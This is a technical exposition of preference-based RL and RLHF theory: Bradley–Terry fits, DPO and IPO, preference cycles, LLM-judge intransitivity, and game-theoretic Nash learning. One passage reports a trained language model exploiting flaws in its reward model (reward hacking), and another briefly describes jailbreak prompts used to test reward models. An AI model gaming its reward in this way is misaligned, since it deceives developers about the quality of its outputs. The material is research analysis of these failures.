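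Jamieson and colleagues also argue that the Borda winner is often the better choice. Suppose one of ten T-shirt designs beats every other 51% of the time, while a second loses narrowly to the first but beats all the rest every time. Their Borda scores are 0.51 and 0.94. The von Neumann winner puts all its probability on the first design, but Jamieson and colleagues think the second should clearly win.

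Their argument is persuasive for T-shirts, but it depends on the other eight designs being a sensible set of opponents. In the running example, adding four more copies of A to the list makes a uniform opponent play A five times in seven. The rewards become 0.529 for A and 0.543 for C, so C overtakes A even though the evaluators' preferences have not changed. The problem is worse for a language model, because there is no natural list of its possible responses.

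Standard RLHF depends on the field in the same way, even though developers never explicitly choose an opponent. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to uniformly sampled pairs ranks the options by Borda score, whatever preferences produced the data. In the running example, the fitted reward is 0.405 for A and 0 for B and C. It predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, when in fact C beats A 60% of the time.

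Munos and colleagues prove more generally that if both responses in each pair come from a policy μ, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model reproduces every response's true win rate against μ, even when it mispredicts individual comparisons. Its reward therefore ranks responses in the same order as r_μ. A developer who fits a reward model and picks the highest-scoring response chooses a best response to the policy that generated the data.

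### Transforming the preference probability

In practice, developers also penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before preference training. The ranking of responses then no longer settles the outcome, because the size of each reward determines how far the policy moves. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a family of objectives, called ΨPO, that makes this choice explicit. Each member maximises

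the average of Ψ(M(y, y′)) − τ KL(π, π_ref),

where y comes from π and y′ from μ. The function Ψ never decreases, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If g(y) is the average of Ψ(M(y, y′)) over the opponent's responses, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) e^(g(y)/τ).

Ψ can be the log odds, Ψ(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of M(y, y′) are r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is r(y) minus a constant, and the objective is ordinary reward maximisation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, g(y) is the win-rate reward, and the method is called identity preference optimisation (IPO).

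The log odds are unbounded, which can make the penalty useless. If evaluators always prefer the first of two responses, its log odds are infinite, so the best policy never gives the second, however large τ is. If the reward is instead the win rate against a uniform opponent, the two responses get 3/4 and 1/4. With a uniform reference policy, IPO then gives the first response with probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 99% for τ = 0.1, 62% for τ = 1 and 51% for τ = 10. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, IPO can change the odds between any two responses from their reference value by at most a factor of e^(1/τ).

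This problem can arise even when evaluators disagree. If they prefer one response 80% of the time, it wins every comparison in 51% of samples of three, and the estimated log odds are then infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran DPO on three comparisons among three responses, in which one response won twice. The policy converged to that response at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO's policy stayed close to the reference when the penalty was strong. They suggest that standard RLHF is less prone to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

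IPO doesn't have to estimate r_μ first. For each recorded comparison, it adjusts the policy so that

ln(π(winner)/π(loser)) − ln(π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser))

moves towards 1/(2τ). The ideal target for a pair is the difference between the two win-rate rewards, divided by τ. A single comparison doesn't reveal that difference, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that substituting the observed result gives the same optimum on average, provided that both responses are independent draws from μ. Each comparison counts twice, with a target of 1/τ for the winner over the loser and 0 for the loser over the winner, and the best compromise is 1/(2τ).

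In one of their experiments, action 1 beats action 2 in 99% of comparisons but loses to actions 3 and 4 in 75%, while action 4 beats every other action 75% of the time. They report that DPO favours action 1 and IPO favours action 4, and attribute this to the 99% result. But if all pairs are equally common, action 4 has the higher average log odds, at 0.82 compared with 0.60 for action 1. Action 1 would have to beat action 2 more than 99.6% of the time to have the higher average. A fitted Bradley–Terry reward also ranks action 4 first, since it has the higher win rate. DPO's preference for action 1 is more likely to come from the sampling of pairs or incomplete training.

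Experiments on larger models give better evidence for bounded rewards. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 with the reward σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is a learned reward model and y′ is a fixed reference response. This reward is the reward model's predicted probability that y beats y′. A separate language model then compared the trained models' responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length. The model trained on raw scores had a win rate of 0.1%, because it had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. The model trained on predicted win probabilities had a win rate of 70.8%.

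Bounding the reward isn't enough. When Fu and colleagues clipped the raw scores to a fixed number of standard deviations around their running mean, the win rate was 0%. They argue that a reward should also rise steeply at first and then level off. The benefit was smaller with a training algorithm that doesn't learn a separate estimate of future reward, so part of it probably comes from stabilizing that estimate.

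The win-rate reward levels off, so a policy that is already much better than its opponent gains little from improving further, as happened with the interface's fixed baseline. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising a response's advantage in hidden reward from 5 to 6 adds less than 0.005 to the win-rate reward, which even a mild penalty can outweigh.

### When win rate and expected reward disagree

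The policy with the highest win rate can differ from the policy with the highest expected reward, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and there is no penalty. In the three-state example from the previous section, the safe action b leads to s₂, while the risky action a leads to s₁ 61% of the time and otherwise to s₃. Under the logistic link, a has a slightly lower average reward than b, but it wins 50.5% of its comparisons with b, so a learner that uses b as its fixed opponent chooses a.

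The link function compresses large differences more than small ones. Reaching s₃ instead of s₂ lowers the reward by 1.386, which is 1.64 times the gain from reaching s₁. The win probability falls by 0.3 in the first case and rises by 0.2 in the second, a ratio of 1.5. The bad outcome therefore counts for slightly less in the win rate than in the expected reward.

Here too, the better action depends on the opponent. Action b wins more comparisons than a against a fixed opponent that always reaches s₃ (80% versus 74.6%), but fewer against one that always reaches s₁ (30% versus 34.3%).

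These differences are small, but larger ones are possible. Suppose a new policy's responses are better than the old policy's by 0.1 in 99% of cases and worse by 100 in the remaining 1%. It wins 52% of comparisons, although its expected reward is lower by 0.9. A bounded reward limits the effect of extreme scores on training, but it also doesn't reflect how bad a rare failure is. It can likewise fail to reflect how good a rare success is, as with the earlier gamble, whose occasional large payoff raised its expected reward but not its win rate.

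Constraints on the policy, like randomness in the environment, can make expected reward and win probability rank policies differently. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose Bradley–Terry rewards are 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and a learner that must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Among the policies it can use, mixing the first two has the highest expected reward, 0.73 compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. But the third response beats that mixture with probability 50/99. A strong penalty for leaving the reference policy can have a similar effect, because it keeps the learner from concentrating on the best response.

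The two objectives agree when preferences are utility-based and the learner can produce any output with certainty. Because the link function is increasing, the output with the highest reward has the highest chance of beating every y′, so it is a best response to every opponent. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that under the Bradley–Terry model this remains true if we first apply any increasing function to the win probability. The objectives also nearly agree when all differences in reward are small, since the logistic link is then almost linear and the win probability is close to 1/2 + (r(y) − r(y′))/4.

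Zhang and Ranganath's analysis favours win rates, but only in a broad sense. They require an evaluation to increase with the probability of winning and to weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. Only averages of some increasing function of the win probability meet both conditions. The plain win rate is one such average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, expected reward is another, with the log odds of winning as the function. Developers still have to choose the function, which determines how much a rare but terrible response counts.

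## What a scalar reward cannot represent

Developers can fit a Bradley–Terry reward to any set of comparisons, even when no reward could match the preferences. The fitted reward can then give the less preferred option a higher score, as it does with A and C in the running example.

### Fitting Bradley–Terry to a circle

If evaluators compare the three pairs equally often, and often enough to reveal the true probabilities, each response's predicted chances of beating the others add up to the same total as its actual chances. This follows from Munos and colleagues' result about win rates. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove the same for Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry rewards on a different scale.

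The actual totals are 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 for A, 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 for B and 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for C. B and C have equal totals, so they get equal rewards, which we can set to zero. A then has the same predicted chance of beating each of them, σ(r(A)), so 2σ(r(A)) = 1.2 and r(A) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

The fitted model gives A a 60% chance against B, B a 50% chance against C and C a 40% chance against A. Each figure is 20 points below the true one. Because the totals must match, the error in A's chance against B has to cancel the error in its chance against C. The same holds for B and C, and more data can't remove these errors.

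The fit also depends on how often evaluators compare each pair. The table sets B's reward to zero throughout.

| Pair compared ten times as often as the others | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
| A and B | 1.21 | 0 | 0.39 | A, C, B |
| B and C | 0.06 | 0 | −0.72 | A, B, C |
| C and A | 0.06 | 0 | 0.35 | C, A, B |

The fit is most accurate on the pair with the most comparisons. C ranks first once evaluators compare it with A more than 2.5 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. If the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, the comparison frequencies would affect only the precision of the estimates.

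In practice, the frequencies reflect choices unrelated to the evaluators' preferences. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between answers from two anonymous language models, ranks the models with the same kind of fit. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) warn that this ranking is sensitive to which models are paired, and note that the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

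### Separating the reward from the circle

Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are differences between rewards, so they sum to zero around any triple because each reward is added once and subtracted once. Balduzzi and colleagues also prove the converse, that a reward fits the table exactly whenever the log-odds sum to zero around every triple.

In the running example they sum to about 2.64. Dividing this sum evenly among the three comparisons gives each a circular part of 0.88, and a reward can represent the rest.

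| Comparison | Log-odds | Part a reward explains | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |

The middle column corresponds to rewards of 0.51 for A, 0 for B and 0.03 for C. These differ slightly from the earlier fit because they minimise squared errors in the log-odds instead of maximising the likelihood. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up. The circular part accounts for 83% of the total, and a reward explains the other 17%.

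This is a small case of the combinatorial Hodge decomposition, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced to ranking under the name HodgeRank. The decomposition splits any set of pairwise comparisons into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part. A least-squares calculation finds the scores, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, because a large remainder means that no ranking describes the data well.

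The certificate only works on data whose comparisons form loops. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, gives evaluators two responses to each conversation. Some difference between two rewards can match any single preference probability, so the remainder for each conversation is zero whatever people prefer. This data can't show whether preferences would form a cycle if a third response were included.

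The number of free parameters needed to describe circular preferences also grows quickly with the number of responses. With m responses, a reward has m − 1 free parameters, while the circular part has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2, as *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes. For 50 responses, the counts are 49 and 1,176. These counts don't measure the size of the circular part, which may still be small in practice.

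Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. The first version beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs, with one number for each, predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. An extended rating, which gives each program two extra numbers to describe circular effects, predicted the right favourite in all three.

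The remainder can be large even when preferences have a consistent order. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 92% of the time. The ranking is clearly A, B, C, yet the circular part is 0.65 per comparison, not far below that of the running example. Under the logistic link, the first two rates imply that A should beat C almost 99% of the time. A link that levels off sooner would fit all three rates perfectly. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games typically have a consistent order, but that the differences in strength don't add up as Elo assumes.

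### How strongly people prefer one response

A scalar reward can lose other information besides circular preferences. When people with different tastes answer the same questions, their comparisons don't record how much each person cares, so replacing the reward with the full table of preference probabilities doesn't recover this information.

Gölz and colleagues measure how far a training method can fall short of the best achievable average utility. In their model, each user has a private utility between 0 and 1 for each response and compares responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a factor β multiplies the difference in utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

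Suppose β = 5 and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from every other response. The remaining 80% get 0 from a and 0.1 from each of the others. The first group chooses a over another response 99% of the time and the second group 38% of the time, so a wins almost exactly half of its comparisons overall. The other responses tie with each other. Yet the average utility of a is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

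A table full of ties looks the same whichever response is the special one. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user answers only one question and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 for β = 5. A method that linked several answers from the same user might do better, but the bound still holds for any method that gives little probability to a response that loses to all the others. The von Neumann winner is one of these.

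The von Neumann winner achieves exactly this bound, so no method that uses only one anonymous answer per user has a lower worst-case distortion. For standard RLHF, when nothing keeps the policy close to a reference model, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the square of this one, or 6.4 for β = 5. They also show that RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, roughly twice that of the von Neumann winner.

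The difference is much larger when the policy has to stay near a reference model. Let β = 10, and suppose nearly all users get a utility of 1 from response c, 0.1 from a and 0 from b. Two users in every 10,000 instead get 1 from b and 0 from the others. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but because of those two users, b beats c slightly more often than a does, about 2.5 times in 10,000 compared with 2.2.

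If c is in nearly every comparison, the fitted reward ranks b above a, even though a beats b 73% of the time. This does no harm as long as the policy can produce c. But if the reference model almost never gives c and the policy can't move far from it, RLHF chooses b, whose average utility is 1/500 of a's. Nash learning, which trains towards the von Neumann winner among the permitted policies, uses the result of a against b directly and chooses a. Given enough data, Nash learning's distortion bound does not depend on how far the policy may move or how often evaluators compare each pair.

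This failure requires the compared responses to differ greatly from those the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference model itself, which is closer to common practice. They know only the lower bound of about β for that case.

### Groups averaged into one evaluator

A fitted reward represents the preferences of a single imaginary evaluator, who may not resemble anyone in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is answering or which instructions they followed.

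They give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 1 for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 0.12, but users prefer answers without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

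Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to the utility of every response, the fitted reward normally ranks responses by their average utility. The ranking can be wrong when hidden context matters more for some responses than for others, as with the grant. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

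An experiment on the HH-RLHF dataset shows the effect in a real reward model. Evaluators chose the more helpful response in one half of the dataset and the more harmless one in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They tested each reward model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

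| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model has no information about which standard each comparison followed, so it blends the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that output a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. This drop reveals the conflict without any labels. Another version scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of cases when it used the average of the distribution, and in 13.4% when it used a pessimistic estimate from the low end. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

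A preference function averages over groups too. M(y, y′) is 0.5 both when everyone is indifferent and when half the people strongly prefer y and the other half strongly prefer y′. Treating preferences as a game therefore keeps circular preferences but, like using a reward, loses how strong the preferences are and which groups hold them.

### How likely cycles are in theory

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* studies when a reward can get the winner of every comparison right, even if it gets the margins wrong. If there are no ties, this is possible exactly when the preferences contain no cycle. Any cycle of more than three responses includes three that form a cycle themselves. If a population is a random mix of the six possible rankings of three responses, it has a cycle about 6% of the time.

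With many responses, at least one cycle is almost certain. Suppose three evaluators each rank all the responses at random. Any three responses then form a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or 43%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%. The paper proves that, for any group of three or more evaluators, the probability of having no cycle falls exponentially with the number of responses. This also holds in a model where some responses tend to rank higher than others, provided that their quality weights stay within fixed limits.

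Those limits matter because they keep many responses close in quality as the number of responses grows. If most responses to a prompt are plainly bad, cycles among the good ones may be much rarer. The theorem also doesn't give the share of comparisons that cycles affect. In the random example, 17 out of 18 triples are consistent regardless of the number of responses.

### How often judges contradict themselves

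Most recent measurements use language models as judges, as developers increasingly do in place of human evaluators. A judge that flipped coins would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. The share can't go much higher in a large set, according to a classical formula that *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses to test judges.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had LLM judges compare three models' answers to the same instruction, two at a time and in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%, little better than choosing at random. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

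Preference cycles can be rare on average but still affect many cases, and some cases far more than others. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges produced cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one, and on the worst document 30% of triples were circular. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) shows a similar pattern in choices between violations of seven moral principles. The four most severe groups of scenarios were each presented in two orders, giving eight cases. A single ranking fitted Llama 4's choices in only one of these cases, although in each of the other seven just one or two of the 35 triples were circular.

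Some of this comes from judges favouring whichever response they read first or last. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only the triples in which every verdict stayed the same when the two summaries were swapped. At most 1.7% of those were circular, and half of the test conditions had no cycles at all. But the filter probably removes close comparisons, where cycles are most common, and it left few triples in some conditions. Finding no cycles among 117 triples is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

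Order effects and chance don't explain all the intransitivity in models' preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare every pair among 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. The tasks involved jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In the dilemmas, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than any single noisy ranking could produce.

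Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from a mixture of several consistent rankings, as in a divided electorate. Such a mixture often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. Human answers to the moral dilemmas also fitted a mixture, with the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common rankings. But the mixtures don't necessarily reflect competing values. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which have one correct order, took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, whereas fitting either Gemma model's answers took only one.

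### When one number is enough

For many purposes, a scalar works well despite these cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all instructions, no cycles remained among 20 models. A Bradley–Terry ranking based on all pairings had a rank correlation of 96.4% with Chatbot Arena, compared with 95.0% for win rates against a fixed baseline. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons did no better than ranking by win rate for three of the four judges.

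A scalar reward can also identify the best response even when it misrepresents preferences among the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, with win rates of 51% to 53%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equally frequent comparisons ranks the fourth response first because it wins the most comparisons overall. Jiang and colleagues expect many rankings to be reliable on a coarse scale but unreliable on a fine one. For example, diners' combined preferences may form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all diners prefer the second group to the first.

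But training moves a policy towards the top of the ranking, where candidates are close in quality and Xu and colleagues found more than twice as many inconsistencies. How much these inconsistencies matter depends on the margins, which a count of cycles does not measure. If every response in a cycle beats the next 51% of the time, a policy that always gives the same response wins at least 49% of its comparisons. In the running example, the best such policy can guarantee only 40%.

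## General preferences as a game between two copies of the environment

In the running example, a learner can do better than any single response only by working with the preference function itself instead of a reward fitted to it. Wang and colleagues show how to do this by turning the search for a von Neumann winner into a game between two players. A von Neumann winner is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

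### The construction

The first step is to give each player a separate copy of the environment. For the cup-carrying robot, there would be two robots in two identical rooms. Each player acts for H steps and produces a trajectory, τ in the first room and τ′ in the second. An evaluator then compares the trajectories. The first player receives 1 if the evaluator prefers τ and 0 otherwise, which is M(τ, τ′) on average, and the second player receives 1 minus the first player's reward. Neither player receives any reward before the end.

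The result is a Markov game, which extends an MDP to several players. Its state is the pair (s, s′) of the two robots' states, and its transitions split into two factors:

P(next s, next s′ | s, s′, a, a′) = P(next s | s, a) × P(next s′ | s′, a′).

Wang and colleagues call this a factored and independent Markov game. Each player's actions affect only their own copy of the environment, and the final payoff is the only connection between the players. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) had already described a similar game, in which each player observes and controls one random process and the payoff depends on both. In that game, the payoff depends on the current states and actions, not on a whole trajectory.

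Each player sees only its own copy of the environment. Its policy chooses each action based on the history of its own states and actions, so the permitted policies are exactly the policies of the original environment. An equilibrium among these policies is a restricted Nash equilibrium.

### Why neither player may watch the other

A deployed model has no opponent to observe, so a policy that depends on an opponent's moves would be useless outside the game. Letting the players observe each other can also change their outputs.

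Suppose the model in the running example writes its response in two steps. It first chooses between A and an opening that B and C share. If it chooses the opening, it then chooses between B and C. If the players can't see each other's choices, the extra step makes no difference. The von Neumann winner chooses A with probability 1/3. Otherwise, it chooses the shared opening and continues with B with probability 1/4 or C with probability 3/4.

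If each player could see the other's first step, a player who chose A would always face C and win only 40% of the time. Each would therefore avoid A, see that the other had too, and choose B, which beats C 70% of the time. In equilibrium, both players always produce B. Outside the game, an opponent may well play A, which beats B 80% of the time, so B is the worst of the three fixed responses.

If policies are restricted, an equilibrium may no longer exist. Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, give the simple example of rock-paper-scissors, which has no equilibrium if the players may not randomise. In their second example, players may randomise but must use the same action probabilities in every state, and again there is no equilibrium. This is true even though the set of permitted policies is convex (any weighted average of two permitted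 policies is also permitted).

Wang and colleagues' restriction avoids this problem because it limits only what a player sees. A player may remember everything that has happened in its own copy, so one policy can reproduce any random choice between several others. The earlier minimax argument therefore still guarantees an equilibrium when there are finitely many states and actions. Policies without memory would not be enough, because a player choosing at random between "left, left" and "right, right" must remember its first move unless the state records it.

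Bowling and Veloso prove that a one-step game has an equilibrium whenever each player's permitted policies form a convex set. The policies within a fixed KL divergence of a reference model form such a set, so developers can impose this limit without losing the equilibrium.

### Equilibria are von Neumann winners

Let π₁ and π₂ be the two players' policies. Because the copies evolve independently and neither player sees the other's copy, the probability of a pair (τ, τ′) is the probability of τ under π₁ times the probability of τ′ under π₂. The first player's average payoff is therefore M(π₁, π₂), the same quantity as in the original problem.

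Now suppose that (π₁, π₂) is a restricted equilibrium.

1. The first player could switch to π₂ and win half the time, since M(π₂, π₂) = 1/2. At equilibrium this is no improvement, so M(π₁, π₂) is at least 1/2.
2. The second player could switch to π₁ and hold the first to 1/2. This is no improvement either, so M(π₁, π₂) is at most 1/2, and hence exactly 1/2.
3. No switch by the second player brings the first below 1/2, so no policy beats π₁. No switch by the first player brings its payoff above 1/2, so no policy beats π₂.

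Both policies are therefore von Neumann winners, though they may differ if the problem has more than one such winner. Conversely, if π is a von Neumann winner, then (π, π) is an equilibrium by definition.

Approximate solutions also transfer. The game and the original problem have the same policies and payoffs, so any pair (π₁, π₂) has the same duality gap in both. A developer needs a single policy, so Wang and colleagues use the first player's. Its duality gap can be up to twice the pair's.

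Flipping a fair coin before each episode to choose between π₁ and π₂ avoids this loss. Suppose π₁ wins 1/2 − b against its strongest opponent and π₂ wins 1/2 − c against its own. The pair's gap is b + c, while the policies' individual gaps are 2b and 2c. The coin-flip policy wins at least 1/2 − (b + c)/2 against any opponent, so its gap is at most b + c. If the players in the running example settle on A and B, the pair has a gap of 0.4, always playing B has a gap of 0.6, and the coin flip has a gap of 0.3.

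### Why one agent can't play both sides

Each copy needs its own agent. If one agent controlled both copies and received the comparison result as its reward, this would be an ordinary single-player problem, but the agent would maximise M(π₁, π₂) over both policies, and the easiest way to win would be to choose a weak opponent. In the running example, it would play A in the first copy and B in the second, because that pair has the highest probability in the table, 0.8.

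In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) prove that this fails when a hidden reward generates the preferences. Their measure, dueling regret, adds up how far the average value of the two policies falls short of the best policy's value. If the single-player algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning its average shortfall per episode tends to zero, its dueling regret grows linearly unless all policies are equally good.

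The agent's reward is the value of π₁ minus the value of π₂, so it is highest when π₁ is the best policy and π₂ is the worst. The agent's shortfall from this maximum is the sum of two nonnegative amounts: how far π₁ is below the best policy in value and how far π₂ is above the worst. If the sum tends to zero on average, both amounts do. The second policy therefore approaches the worst one, and the dueling regret per episode approaches half the difference between the best and worst values.

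The first policy approaches the best one, so a developer could keep it and discard the second. The lemma matters most when both outputs affect people during training, such as when a chatbot offers its users two answers to choose from. With general preferences, even the first policy may be poor. If M(B, C) were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the agent would play B against C, and its first policy would lose to A 80% of the time.

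The game solves this by rewarding the second player for winning. Kausik and colleagues instead keep a single agent but restrict it to policies that could still be the best given the data. Among those, the agent plays the pair whose difference in value is most uncertain. With suitable confidence sets, the dueling regret over T episodes then grows only as √T.

### Learning from preferences over whole trajectories

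If evaluators judge only the final state, each player can run a no-regret algorithm on its own copy. For judgments of whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt OMLE, the optimistic likelihood method that they also used for hidden rewards. The learner starts with a set of candidate transition models and a set of candidate preference functions, and assumes that each set contains the true one. Every round has four steps:

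1. Find the policy and the surviving candidates that together give the highest win rate against the strongest opponent. This policy plays in the first copy.
2. Find the opponent and the surviving candidates that give this policy its lowest win rate. This opponent plays in the second copy.
3. Run both policies and ask an evaluator to compare the two trajectories. If the environment requires it, run further policies to learn the transitions.
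4. Discard poorly fitting candidates by the same likelihood test as in P-OMLE.

The final policy picks one of the first player's past policies at random before each episode.

The win rate from step 1 is at least 1/2, because the true models are still among the candidates and the von Neumann winner achieves 1/2 under them. The win rate from step 2 is no higher than what the policy can guarantee. If the two win rates are close, the policy is nearly a von Neumann winner. If they are far apart, some surviving candidates predict different results for the match the learner is about to run, so the actual result helps rule some of them out.

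To reach a duality gap of ε, the number of rounds is at most about

d_P E ln|P| / ε² + d_M ln|M| / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning the transitions. |P| is the number of candidate transition models, and d_P measures how long a model can fit all earlier trajectories and still mispredict those of a new policy. E is the number of exploratory policies that the learner runs for each player's policy. It is 1 for many environments, but it can be as large as the number of actions to the power m when the learner needs its last m observations to work out the current state. With five actions and m = 3, that is 125.

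The second term accounts for learning the preferences. |M| is the number of candidate preference functions and d_M is their eluder dimension, which here limits how many pairs of trajectories can have preferences far from the learner's predictions.

Wang and colleagues call this bound the sample complexity, but it counts rounds, and therefore comparisons, rather than episodes. Each round can also include 2E exploratory episodes, so the number of episodes can be larger by a factor of about E. Their bound for P-OMLE includes this factor.

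Unlike the bound for P-OMLE, this one contains neither H² nor 1/α², because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the algorithm doesn't need to convert them into rewards. But a small error in win probability can correspond to a large error in reward, so the two bounds don't guarantee the same accuracy.

The class of preference functions is also larger than a class of rewards. Suppose each trajectory has k features, and M(τ, τ′) is 1/2 plus a weighted sum of products of one feature of τ with one of τ′. Because M(τ, τ′) and M(τ′, τ) must add up to 1, there are k(k − 1)/2 free weights. With 20 features, that is 190 weights, compared with 20 for a linear reward. Since d_M and ln|M| both grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights, the preference term is about 90 times as large as it would be with 20 weights. Without this structure, the learner would need a separate probability for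 every pair of trajectories.

Some problems are this hard. Kausik and colleagues consider a combination lock with H digits and A options for each. If feedback comes only after the last digit, every algorithm has regret of at least about √(A^H T) over T episodes. A lock with four digits and ten options for each has 10,000 combinations. If feedback comes after each digit, the learner can solve the digits one at a time, and the relevant dimension falls from about 10,000 to 10.

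This lower bound for learning from scores also applies to learning from comparisons. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) give a reduction in the opposite direction, from scores to preferences. The reduction runs two policies, observes a score of 0 or 1 for each trajectory, reports the higher-scoring trajectory as the winner and breaks ties with a coin flip. Any algorithm that learns from comparisons can therefore learn from scores, so learning from comparisons can't be fundamentally easier.

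### Comparison with an earlier algorithm

Chen and colleagues had already proposed PbOP, an algorithm for general preferences. It keeps the policies that, after allowing for uncertainty, win at least half of their comparisons with every other policy, then plays the pair with the greatest uncertainty. Its regret over K episodes grows as √K. When transitions and preferences are linear in known features, this regret matches their lower bound except for logarithmic factors and a factor of √H.

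They assume that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy. Wang and colleagues point out that this is always true if policies can randomise, because the von Neumann winner is such a policy.

PbOP's regret, however, is a weaker measure than the duality gap. It adds up how far the von Neumann winner's win rate against each policy the learner plays exceeds one half. In the running example, the winner gets exactly one half against each of A, B and C, so even a learner that always plays B has zero regret. PbOP's rule for keeping policies is stricter than low regret requires, but PbOP's theorem doesn't guarantee a small duality gap, whereas the theorem for the optimistic likelihood algorithm does.

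Both algorithms are computationally difficult, because a policy may need memory to do well when evaluators judge the whole trajectory. Kausik and colleagues describe a task in which the state changes at random and the learner must take one action until a certain state appears, then the other action from then on. A policy with memory always succeeds, while one that depends only on the current state and the time succeeds at most 75% of the time.

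The number of policies with memory grows quickly. With two states, two actions, four steps and a fixed starting state, a policy must specify an action for each of 85 possible histories, so there are 2^85, or about 4 × 10²⁵, deterministic policies. PbOP must find the policies that no other policy clearly beats, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is computationally inefficient.

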